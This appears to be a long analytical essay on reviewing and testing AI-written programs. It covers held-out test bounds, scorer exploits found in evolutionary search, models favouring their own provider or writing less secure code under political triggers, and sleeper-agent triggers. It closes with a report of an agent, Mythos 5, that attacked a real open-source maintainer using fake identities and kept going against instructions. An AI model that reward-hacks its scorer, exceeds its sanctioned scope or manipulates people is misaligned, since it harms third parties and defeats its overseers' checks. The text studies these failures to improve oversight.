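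Reading a program's code can help show whether it will work on longer inputs. In one experiment, researchers gave LLM-PV 10-bit inputs and then tested the resulting programs on inputs of up to 100 bits. On two tasks the programs remained perfectly accurate, while trained networks fell to about 50% accuracy. Only 1,024 10-bit inputs exist, so a program that just listed their answers could have passed every held-out test at that length. A reader could immediately tell such a list from a general rule.

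A different problem arises if the language model tends to propose programs that fail on very few inputs. If 100 of its 1,000 proposals are faulty and each faulty program fails on 10% of inputs, 100 tests will catch practically all of them. If each fails on 1 input in 10,000, about 99 of the 100 will pass. The bound holds in both cases, but in the second the tests barely change the share of faulty programs among those that remain. Detecting this tendency requires testing the model itself, not just one program.

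The proof also assumes that the held-out scores don't influence the language model. But evolutionary systems such as FunSearch use the scores to decide which programs to vary next. After many rounds, the programs may fit accidents of the test cases. The formulas above don't cover this case, because the scores have influenced which programs the model generated.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a bound for searches with feedback. In its method, the only feedback is whether each new submission beats the best so far. If the search makes *T* submissions and *j* of them are improvements, counting the first, the number of possible feedback sequences up to the last improvement is at most the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 items from *T* − 1. The proof needs to cover only one result for each sequence. With 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000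 held-out examples, there are about 14 million sequences, and the measured error is within 4.7 percentage points of the true error. Full numerical scores allow far more sequences, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

In Bertran and colleagues' experiments with AI agents that train machine-learning models, ordinary feedback did little harm. On eight datasets, a new agent working from a 32-token description could largely match the results without access to the held-out data. But when the researchers gave agents that data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on the held-out data than on fresh data.

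Competition results suggest a larger gap. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing an agent's final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain would appear even without overfitting, because the hidden score also decides the medals.

### Programs that exploit their scorer

All of these bounds concern the score, which may not measure the task properly. A program can then score well through a flaw in the scorer, which researchers call reward hacking. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, describe a clear case. They ran three evolutionary searches on a problem in which a program must order database transactions so that they all finish quickly. There were three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score was

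1,000,000 / (1 + total time).

The best program that scheduled every transaction took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another took 46 units and scored 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. The validity check confirmed only that the output was a proper ordering of the transactions it contained. A third program left out about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973.

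More held-out workloads would not have exposed the fault, because the program could skip transactions in all of them and still score well. More searching made the exploit easier to find. It turned up in 2 of 40 runs of one search method, so three runs would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. A valve scorer would have the same flaw if it divided the number of right answers by the number of answers given, because a rule that answered only the easy cases would get a perfect score.

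*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) reports several such flaws in scorers that earlier researchers had used. One task is to reorder the rows of a table. A program that discarded the table and returned one constant row repeatedly scored 0.994, while the best program that did not exploit the flaw scored 0.737. On another task, a program replaced the scorer's correlation function with one that always returned a billion.

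Some programs gained access to the hidden data. In one task, a program plans how to spread work across machines, and the plan is scored on the next recorded workload, which the program is not supposed to see. Programs that read the file containing that workload raised their score from 0.25 to 0.44. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a second leak through the programs' printed output, which the search received as feedback. Early programs printed their inputs, and later ones contained the answers, which raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201. The scorer replayed the same workloads in the same order each time, so these examples were no longer effectively held out.

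Readable code makes such exploits easier to diagnose, but only if someone inspects it. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for programs that select which parts of a language model's working memory to delete. Two programs scored 95.6, the same as deleting nothing, because a few characters were missing from the line that selects what to keep and the programs therefore deleted nothing. After the researchers corrected that line, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. In a later run, a program with the same flaw scored 95.6 and displaced the leader, a working program that had scored 90.7.

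That displacement matters because evolutionary search builds on high-scoring programs, so one exploit can spread through later generations. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes having a second AI agent read each program and exclude suspected exploits from further use. The agent may catch flaws that fixed checks miss, but its judgement is also opaque. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) used a cruder filter after finding programs that located the scorer in the running software and used it to compare options. Legitimate programs reached about 0.01 on that task, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter would also discard a real breakthrough that scored above the threshold, and it misses exploits that score below it.

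The most direct repair is to the scorer. For the scheduling problem, that means checking that every transaction appears. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run candidate programs in a separate process, give them only public inputs, and withhold their printed output from the search.

A second, hidden score can also help. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The agent sees a public score while it works, but the system keeps a rewrite only if it improves a hidden score on private data. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the scorer, fell from 55% to 32% over the run. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the hidden score.

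## Detecting preferences across many programs

A held-out test evaluates one program, but a guidance model's preference may not show in any single program. Suppose 1,000 engineers send the model the same four valve cases, and 900 of them get back "last reading above 80". Each of the 900 has a passing program that a careful person might well have written. Only someone who sees all 1,000 programs can tell how strongly the model favors "last reading", and that 900 pipes now have a valve that does not respond to a spike once it has subsided.

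### Comparing like with like

The count of 900 doesn't show that the preference is specific to this model, because most human programmers might pick the same rule. A tester needs a baseline to compare the count with.

The tester can keep the model the same and change a detail of the prompt that is irrelevant to the task. For example, the tester might ask 500 times for a valve rule for a brewery and 500 times for one for a dairy, in otherwise identical prompts. If the pipes are identical, both sets should contain about the same share of "last reading" rules. The tester can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. If control models with no known reason to share the preference choose "last reading" just as often, the rule is probably just a common choice.

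The tester has to repeat each prompt because a language model picks its words partly at random. Small changes in wording also affect the output. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested three models and found that changing a single character in a prompt could turn secure code into vulnerable code. A gap between the brewery and the dairy may therefore have nothing to do with either business. Trying a bakery and a laundry as well would show how much the share varies when nothing of interest has changed.

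A tester who tries many changes will also find some gaps by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, each harmless change has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so 120 harmless changes raise six on average. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values (the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone) from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th of *m* with 5% × *i*/*m*. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to about 5%.

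### Services and libraries in older models

The best-measured preferences concern which outside services and libraries a program uses. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of its researchers had asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a speech-recognition program. The model replaced the free service in the code with a paid one from Google.

Zhang and colleagues then sent 17,014 prompts to seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt contained code that already used a service, the models replaced it with another provider's service in 2% of responses. A developer who sees one such swap cannot recognise a pattern, but the researchers had 11,582 swaps to examine, and Google was the most common replacement provider.

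Over 78% of the speech-recognition programs that the models wrote from scratch used Google's services. That alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because DeepSeek-V2.5, which comes from a Chinese company with no stake in Google, used them in 98.6% of its programs. Popularity doesn't fully explain the models' choices either, since Microsoft held 23% of the cloud market but its services appeared in only 2% of the programs for cloud hosting.

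In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models of a similar age. They described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very fast, and asked each model 100 times for the initial code. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

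The researchers also asked the models which language would suit each project best. The top recommendation and the language the model mostly used matched in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A reviewer therefore has to learn a model's preferences by counting what it writes rather than by asking it.

### VIBench

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, added the control models that the earlier work lacked. Their benchmark, VIBench, measures whether a model favours the services of the company behind it. In each of its 20 scenarios, such as sending messages between programs or storing files, several providers offer a comparable service.

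The benchmark compares ten models tied to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It counts Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. Each scenario has four small tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain instruction, a program with gaps to fill, and an instruction with a list of suitable services. Each model answers every prompt five times, producing 1,200 programs per model and 15,600 in all.

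Software then searches each program for the names of libraries, addresses and services that identify a provider. A program that uses two providers counts as half for each. Two of the researchers labelled 400 outputs by hand. The final search rules matched the settled labels on 397 of them, but the team had used the same 400 outputs to refine the rules.

For scenario *s*, let *p<sub>s</sub>* be the share of a model's programs that use its own provider, and *c<sub>s</sub>* the share of the control models' programs that use that same provider. The score is

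VIB = ∑<sub>*s*</sub> *w<sub>s</sub>* (*p<sub>s</sub>* − *c<sub>s</sub>*),

where *w<sub>s</sub>* is the fraction of the model's programs that belong to scenario *s*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google in 47.0% of its programs. The three controls did so in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, or 28.2% on average, so the excess is 18.8 percentage points.

To see how much of an excess could be due to chance, Catal and colleagues redrew the prompts at random 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time. They kept the five answers to each prompt together because such answers tend to be alike and so aren't independent evidence. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a *p*-value of 0.0286, the eighth smallest of ten, so its limit was 0.04 and the score counted as significant. It would not have been significant under the Bonferroni correction, which would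 have set the limit at 0.005.

The researchers also used ten of the models, seven of them tied to a provider, as tool-using agents to write a set of ten files. Four files matched the small tasks, two were helpers, and four did something unrelated that any provider's services could handle, such as translating text for customers in the messaging scenario. The last column of the table shows how often the unrelated files used the model's own provider when the first file had done so.

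| Model | Excess, direct (points) | Excess, as agent (points) | Persistence in unrelated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 | +39.2 | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.5 | +16.3 | 51.2% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 | 66.1% |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 | +18.2 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.5 | +6.9 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |
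| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 | 77.8% (9 runs) |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 | 14.3% (7 runs) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | not tested | not tested |

All the excesses are statistically significant except those of GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in direct generation. Six of the ten models favoured their own provider in direct generation, but two avoided theirs. Two models from the same company can have opposite preferences, so a reviewer who tests one model learns little about its successor.

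The size of an excess depends heavily on the controls. The excess for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be about 13 points against Mistral's model alone and about 28 against xAI's alone. Redrawing the prompts doesn't capture this uncertainty, because the three control models stay the same. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small also used Google in 41.7% of its programs, 13.5 points more than the controls, though IBM has no reason to promote Google. An excess of that size can evidently arise without any tie to the provider. Catal and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence of intent or of a causal preference for a model's own company.

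The prompt's wording also affected the excess. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an excess of 30.9 points with plain instructions, but no detectable excess when the prompt listed alternatives. For Nova Pro, listing alternatives raised the excess from 4.9 points to 16.8.

In agent work, four models together chose their own provider 67.3% of the time when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. VIBench shuffles the list, but a tester who always put Google first could easily mistake this order effect for a preference. When the researchers repeated the agent test with different software for running the agents, the large excesses remained, but those of Granite and Qwen 3.6 Plus nearly disappeared.

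The persistence figures are harder to interpret because they have no baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 71.4% of the four main files, so some of its 90.3% persistence probably reflects a general preference for Google rather than the choice made in the first file. People who maintain the software may care less about the cause than about the result, which is that most of the project depends on one company although nobody decided that it should.

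### A change of customer

Dependence on a provider is more a commercial problem than a safety one, and less serious than the problem the security firm CrowdStrike looked for. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025), tests whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, writes less secure code when the prompt mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China.

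The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of a sentence about who the code was for. The versions combined a type of customer, such as a bank, with a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. They sent every pairing of task and sentence five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. With no customer named, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one example, the model generated a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution with passwords written directly into the code, along with an assurance that the program followed best practice.

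This comparison changes two things at once, since the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. The matching control would be a prompt that mentions an industrial control system but no place. CrowdStrike tested that prompt but doesn't report the result.

A language model judged the code on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's independent scores for 85 of the responses, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If a judge is right about 90% of vulnerable programs and 90% of sound ones whoever the customer is, its errors shrink any real gap between customers by a fifth but don't create one. A judge that reacts to the customer's name could create a false one. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) shows that irrelevant framing can sway AI reviewers. Llama 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable C and C++ samples with a neutral prompt, but only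 54% with a positively framed one. It was a poor reviewer in any case, because it flagged sound code about as often as vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike's researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. They suggest that training it to follow the Chinese government's positions may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. They call this one possible explanation and say they lack the information to determine the cause.

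### How many programs a test needs

The number of programs that a tester needs for each version of the prompt is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates of vulnerable code. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the test's *power*). For 19% and 27.2%, this gives

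7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.0067 ≈ 410.

CrowdStrike had 250 programs for each version of the sentence, from 50 tasks with five answers each. With that many, a real gap of this size would reach significance only about 59% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons with the baseline would raise the number needed to about 1,000 programs per version. CrowdStrike reports significant results for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, but does not say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. It may have combined several customers for each place or group, which would give larger samples. Even so, the most striking of 121 results is likely to overstate the true effect, because chance affects which result is the largest.

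The formula treats every program as independent, but five answers to one task usually resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to five different tasks. Both versions of the prompt use the same 50 tasks, though, so a tester can compare the two versions on each task and remove the effect of differences in difficulty. The 410 is therefore a guide for planning, and the final analysis should group the answers by task, as VIBench does.

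Smaller gaps quickly become expensive to find. Telling 19% from 20% takes about 25,000 programs per version.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the LessWrong user gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. The main one compared two of the triggers with a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each, and found no noticeable difference. But a comparison with 100 programs per version would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. Another attempt used 282 samples and an automatic code scanner instead of an AI judge. If each version had 282 programs, the chance of detecting the same rise was still only about 64%.

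The baseline was also very different, with the judge rating 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no background in security. The attempts are a reason to doubt the original result, but they are too small and too different from the original study to refute it.

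Testers should also check which copy of a model they are using. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from the mostly Western baseline models, but the copy that Amazon hosts did not. Neither copy differed from them on 100 questions about US politics. The answers were prose rather than programs, but a similar difference between copies could affect a test of code.

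The closest thing to a replication on a newer model comes from Hirundo, a company that repairs AI models for customers. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the customer. Hirundo then attacked the running programs with ready-made exploits, which is better evidence than a judge's score. The attacks succeeded against 70% of the 190 programs written for a US defence contractor and 59% of the 190 written for a Chinese one. Both customers are defence contractors, so they are better matched than CrowdStrike's pair.

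An 11-point gap at that sample size has a *p*-value of about 0.025. However, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Hirundo used only the task with the clearest gap out of 11. Unless Hirundo chose that task on separate data, the significance threshold should be nearer 0.005, which the result would not meet. The same article found no third-party replication as of November 1, 2026. Luria also cites a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government.

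CrowdStrike and Hirundo both sell security services, and Hirundo's report advertises its own repaired version of the model. Commercial interests can influence which triggers, tasks and results a company publishes, though that is no reason to dismiss their numbers. An independent team could cheaply resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its prompts and planned analysis in advance and then generating about 1,000 programs per version.

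### Whether a preference does harm

A measured preference may be sensible. Twist and colleagues list some advantages of preferring Python and well-known libraries: the code is easier to read, more likely to run and more compatible with other people's. A model may also know its own company's services best and make fewer mistakes with them. VIBench can't test this explanation, because it records which provider a program uses but not how well the program works. In the valve example too, the count shows only the preference, and someone who knows the pipes has to judge whether it is sensible.

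This defence is weaker for security flaws, since a Tibetan customer does not need passwords written into the code. An innocent cause is still possible, because a prompt that names a demanding customer may lead the model to write a longer program, which has more places for errors.

Careful review reduces the harm from the preference when flaws are visible in the code, but it removes the harm only if reviewers catch every flaw. If they catch 95%, about 10 vulnerable programs in every 1,000 get through when 19% are vulnerable before review, and about 14 when 27.2% are. The customer whose name leads to the higher rate is still worse off, but both customers are far safer than without review.

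Review helps much less when the individual program has nothing wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with experience in research or software development some of the responses in which a model had swapped the service. The participants accepted the response in 87% of their votes. Some may have noticed the swap and not minded, but when the researchers pointed out one such change, 66% called it unnecessary.

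### Triggers nobody thought to test

The preferences described so far probably arose by accident, but someone who can tamper with a model's training could also plant one. The altered model would write ordinary code until a particular word or phrase appeared in the prompt, and then write flawed code. Luria notes that safety researchers call such a model a sleeper agent.

Matched prompts can expose a planted trigger only if they include it. CrowdStrike knew what to test because the politically sensitive subjects were easy to guess. An attacker would choose a less obvious trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and testing each phrase with 410 programs would require about a trillion programs.

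Random sampling also misses rare failures, as it does in held-out tests. For example, the trigger may be the name of one waterworks, which never comes up in the sample but appears in every prompt the waterworks sends. Its engineers should at least test the model on their own prompts, with and without the name. They can also leave out details the task doesn't need, though this fails if the trigger is a word the task requires, such as "valve".

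Another approach is to look inside the model, which doesn't require guessing a trigger phrase first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal activity of two models and searches for features that only one of them has. The method found a feature in DeepSeek-R1, and one in Qwen3, connected with the Chinese government's positions. The researchers strengthened and weakened each feature while the model answered 30 political questions, and had another AI model rate how closely the answers followed the official line. However, a search that finds nothing does not prove that no trigger exists.

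## Fixed programs and programs written anew

A planted trigger can do harm only while the guidance model is writing a program. Suppose the engineer asks the model for one valve rule, reviews it, and from then on runs it unchanged without the model. A trigger word in someone's prompt next year will not affect this valve, because the rule's text and the software that runs it determine its output for every input.

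Other systems keep calling the network. Let *x* be the current readings and *G* the guidance model, along with any search and checks around it. There are three common arrangements:

- **Frozen:** the output is *p*(*x*), where *G* produced the program *p* once.
- **Re-synthesised periodically:** the output is *p<sub>t</sub>*(*x*), where *G* produced *p<sub>t</sub>* from the data available at update *t*.
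- **Synthesised at every decision:** the output is *G*(*x*)(*x*), meaning that the network writes a program for these readings and the computer runs it on them.

Predicting what the valve will do requires no knowledge of *G* if the program is frozen. But if the network writes a new program for every decision, predicting the valve requires predicting what *G* will write, which nobody can read from the weights.

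Suppose the network writes a new valve rule every minute, and each rule must pass the engineer's four original cases. Three minutes might go like this:

| Readings | Rule the network writes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 78, 85 | shut if the last reading is above 80 | shut |
| 95, 95, 95 | shut if the rise from first to last is above 10 | leave open |
| 84, 78, 70 | shut if the highest reading is above 80 | shut |

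Every rule is readable and passes the check, but none of the three would have produced this sequence of actions alone. Each rule runs on only one set of readings, so its behavior on other readings doesn't affect the pipe.

The network also has far more freedom if it writes a new rule every minute than if it writes one that is then frozen. Since 145 single-comparison rules pass the four cases, choosing a frozen rule is a single choice of about 7.2 bits. With a new rule every minute, the network can choose one more bit whenever the passing rules disagree on the readings, which adds up to as many as 100 bits over 100 such windows.

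| | Frozen | New program every month | New program for every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Once, before use | Once per version | Every program, before it acts |
| Prediction | Work through the text | The same, until the next update | Requires predicting what the network will write |
| Replay | Run the program on the logged inputs | The same, using the version installed at the time | The saved program repeats the action, but the network may write a different one |
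| Editing | The edit lasts | The edit lasts until the next update | The edit changes one decision |
| Rollback | Reinstall an earlier version | Reinstall the last good version | Restore an earlier network, which is also unreadable |

At one rule a minute, a reviewer would face 1,440 rules a day. Spending half a minute on each would take 12 hours.

### People repairing frozen programs

An early experiment tested directly whether people can repair synthesised control programs. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, built a system called LEAPS for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS gets no examples of the right behaviour, only a reward for doing well. It works in four steps:

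1. It generates 50,000 random programs, most of which serve as training data.
2. A network learns to convert programs into lists of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers.
3. For a new task, the search draws a batch of such lists, decodes each one into a program, runs the programs and collects their rewards. It draws the next batch near the best ones.
4. When the search ends, it returns the best program.

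After the fourth step, Karel runs the program without the network. The program can still react to its surroundings, because the language has loops and conditions. In one task the robot must climb a staircase to a marker, which a program can do by repeating a four-step climb until the robot reaches it. LEAPS solved this task on a 12 × 12 grid, and the same program scored full marks on a 100 × 100 grid, where no competing method scored above zero. Someone who reads the loop can predict that it will work on the larger grid, because nothing in it depends on the grid's size.

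Trivedi and colleagues then asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve programs that did poorly on three tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97.1% on average, and five edits raised it by 125%. Nobody could get similar gains in a neural controller by changing three of its weights by hand.

The experiment was small, since the acknowledgements thank only three people for taking part. The programs must also have been unusually weak to start with. Rewards could not exceed 1, and the average LEAPS program scored between 0.45 and 0.81 on these tasks, so a perfect repair of an average program would have raised its score by at most 122%. The result shows that people can improve a bad program when they can see its score, but not that they could predict what a program would do before running it.

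The learned prior also limited the programs available to edit. On a task that requires collecting a marker from every square, LEAPS scored 0.45 and an ordinary neural controller scored 0.90. Trivedi and colleagues attribute LEAPS's lower score to its random training programs, most of which were shorter and simpler than the program the task needs.

Later work has done little to settle how well people understand control programs. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) calls a controller interpretable if a person can understand, explain and predict its behaviour. *DiPRL* (2026) presents a new way to learn such programs but leaves tests with people to future work. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of 4 because large ones are hard to understand, although its theory implies that deeper programs perform better. A designer who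 wants a fixed program that people can review may therefore have to accept one that performs worse.

### An AI written in plain code

*Constructability*, a forum post by Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, proposes extending this approach to whole AI systems. It suggests having language models write an AI in plain or nearly plain code instead of training one by adjusting weights. Developers would start with a simple system and add each feature or correction as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging. In the long run, a superhuman black-box coder would write the code, and people would audit and deploy it. Gédéon and Segerie expect that reviewers could more easily spot back doors and power-seeking behaviour in such a system. They acknowledge that the plan may not be feasible yet.

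If it worked, it would answer the relocation argument even for an AI that writes new programs as it runs. The map from situations to programs would be code, so a person could in principle trace why the AI wrote a particular program. The language model that built the AI would remain opaque, but it would have no part in the AI's later decisions.

Large programs are hard to understand, even in plain code. People needed experiments to understand c14, a short program for packing bins, and a generally capable AI written this way might run to many millions of lines. Small pull requests help a reviewer see what each change does, but two harmless-looking changes can interact badly. *Constructability* also allows hybrid systems, and any neural network left inside would bring back part of the original problem.

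### Updates on a schedule

A system built by pull requests and a valve rule that the network rewrites every month both stay fixed between changes. The engineer can review each version and compare it with the last by looking for inputs on which the two give different outputs. If the new version works badly, the engineer can restore the old one, which is still on file.

Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow drift. If the threshold starts at 80 and rises by 2 every month, no reviewer sees a change of more than 2, but after eight months the valve stays open at 95. The engineer can prevent this by also comparing every version with the original and with a fixed requirement.

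If the engineer lowers the threshold from 80 to 75 by hand, the next update may undo the change. To make it last, the engineer has to add it to the specification, for example as a case in which the valve shuts at a steady 78.

The program can also affect the data used to write its successor. If it shuts a valve at 80, the pressure may never reach 90, and the log will then contain no cases at 90. A specification built only from recent data will not cover the behaviour at 90, so the network will determine it. Keeping the old cases in the specification avoids this.

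A milder update changes only the program's numerical parameters. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model writes the control program and a numerical optimiser tunes its parameters. An engineer could keep the program's structure fixed and repeat only the tuning each month. The update would not use the language model, and the reviewer would have a few numbers to check.

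### Actions that people could read but not explain

AI agents that act by writing code are at the other extreme. A language model receives a task, writes a command or short program, reads the result and writes the next one, often hundreds of times. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing such agents on cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

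In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as going beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

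Readable actions helped a great deal here. The maintainer could reject the code without knowing anything about the model's weights. After a security alert, AISI's staff quickly found the code change in the agent's record and stopped all the runs within an hour. But AISI could not determine from the record why the agent had made the change. In August, it could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the agent had believed they were part of a fictional test.

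Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the decision with changes. During long tasks, an agent's history is regularly replaced by a summary to save space. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

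After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run the investigators observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The equivalent question about a frozen valve rule is whether the valve would have shut if the middle reading had been 95, and anyone can answer it exactly from the rule's text. For Mythos 5, the investigators had to run the model repeatedly, which gave them a frequency. Their additions to the summary resemble people's edits to LEAPS programs, but an edited LEAPS program always follows its new text, whereas Mythos 5 sometimes acted against a written instruction. Its answers to questions were also a poor guide to what it would do, much as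 the coding models studied by Twist and colleagues often recommended one programming language and used another.

Järviniemi and colleagues also read the model's reasoning and answers. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They see this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by training that rewards finishing tasks. They call the evidence for this cause fairly indirect, because they lack the training details and experimental data needed for a confident explanation.

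Replacing the model is the closest equivalent to a rollback, but it is hard to judge what the replacement changes. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop would carry over to real use. If two versions of a frozen program differed this much, an engineer could look up the changed lines.

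Reviewing what agents have done also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. To look for more, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read those. Anthropic instead had Claude, itself an opaque model, review them, and it found no further cases as serious.

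### Checking every new program

A system can check each new program before running it. If the check is sound, every program that passes has the property being checked. But suppose the check is imperfect, and 1 in 10,000 of the network's programs is faulty and still passes. An engineer who freezes one program has a 0.01% chance of getting a faulty one, while a system that writes a program every minute will run about one faulty program a week. However, if the frozen program is faulty, it will fail every time an input triggers the fault.

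A sequence of programs may be unsafe even if each program passes a sound check. For example, a tank might have an inlet, an outlet, and a pressure that must never exceed 80. The pressure rises by 5 a minute when the inlet is open and the outlet is shut, and otherwise stays at 60. The check accepts a program if the pressure is at most 80 when the program finishes.

| Step | Inlet | Outlet | Pressure | Check |
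|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | shut | open | 60 | – |
| Program 1: shut the outlet | shut | shut | 60 | pass |
| Program 2: open the inlet | open | shut | 60 | pass |
| Five minutes later, no new program | open | shut | 85 | – |

Each program would be harmless without the other, and the pressure check is correct both times. Testing sequences instead of single programs soon becomes impractical, because 20 permitted programs can form about 10 trillion sequences of ten.

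The engineer can instead check a stronger property, called an *invariant*, such as "the pressure is at most 80, and the inlet is never open while the outlet is shut". The invariant holds at the start. If the check accepts only programs that preserve it throughout their run, starting from any state in which it holds, then it holds throughout any sequence of accepted programs. The pressure therefore stays within the limit whatever programs the network writes. The check would accept program 1 and reject program 2. If the programs came in the opposite order, it would accept opening the inlet and reject shutting the outlet.

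So checks on single programs can make sequences safe, but only if someone finds the right invariant and the check has access to everything the invariant depends on. The tank has only two valves and a pressure gauge, whereas the agents in AISI's test acted on a website full of other people, where the relevant facts included who owned an account and what a stranger believed. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A check that restarted with each run would have missed that connection, and a sandbox would have helped only if it had blocked access to the website.

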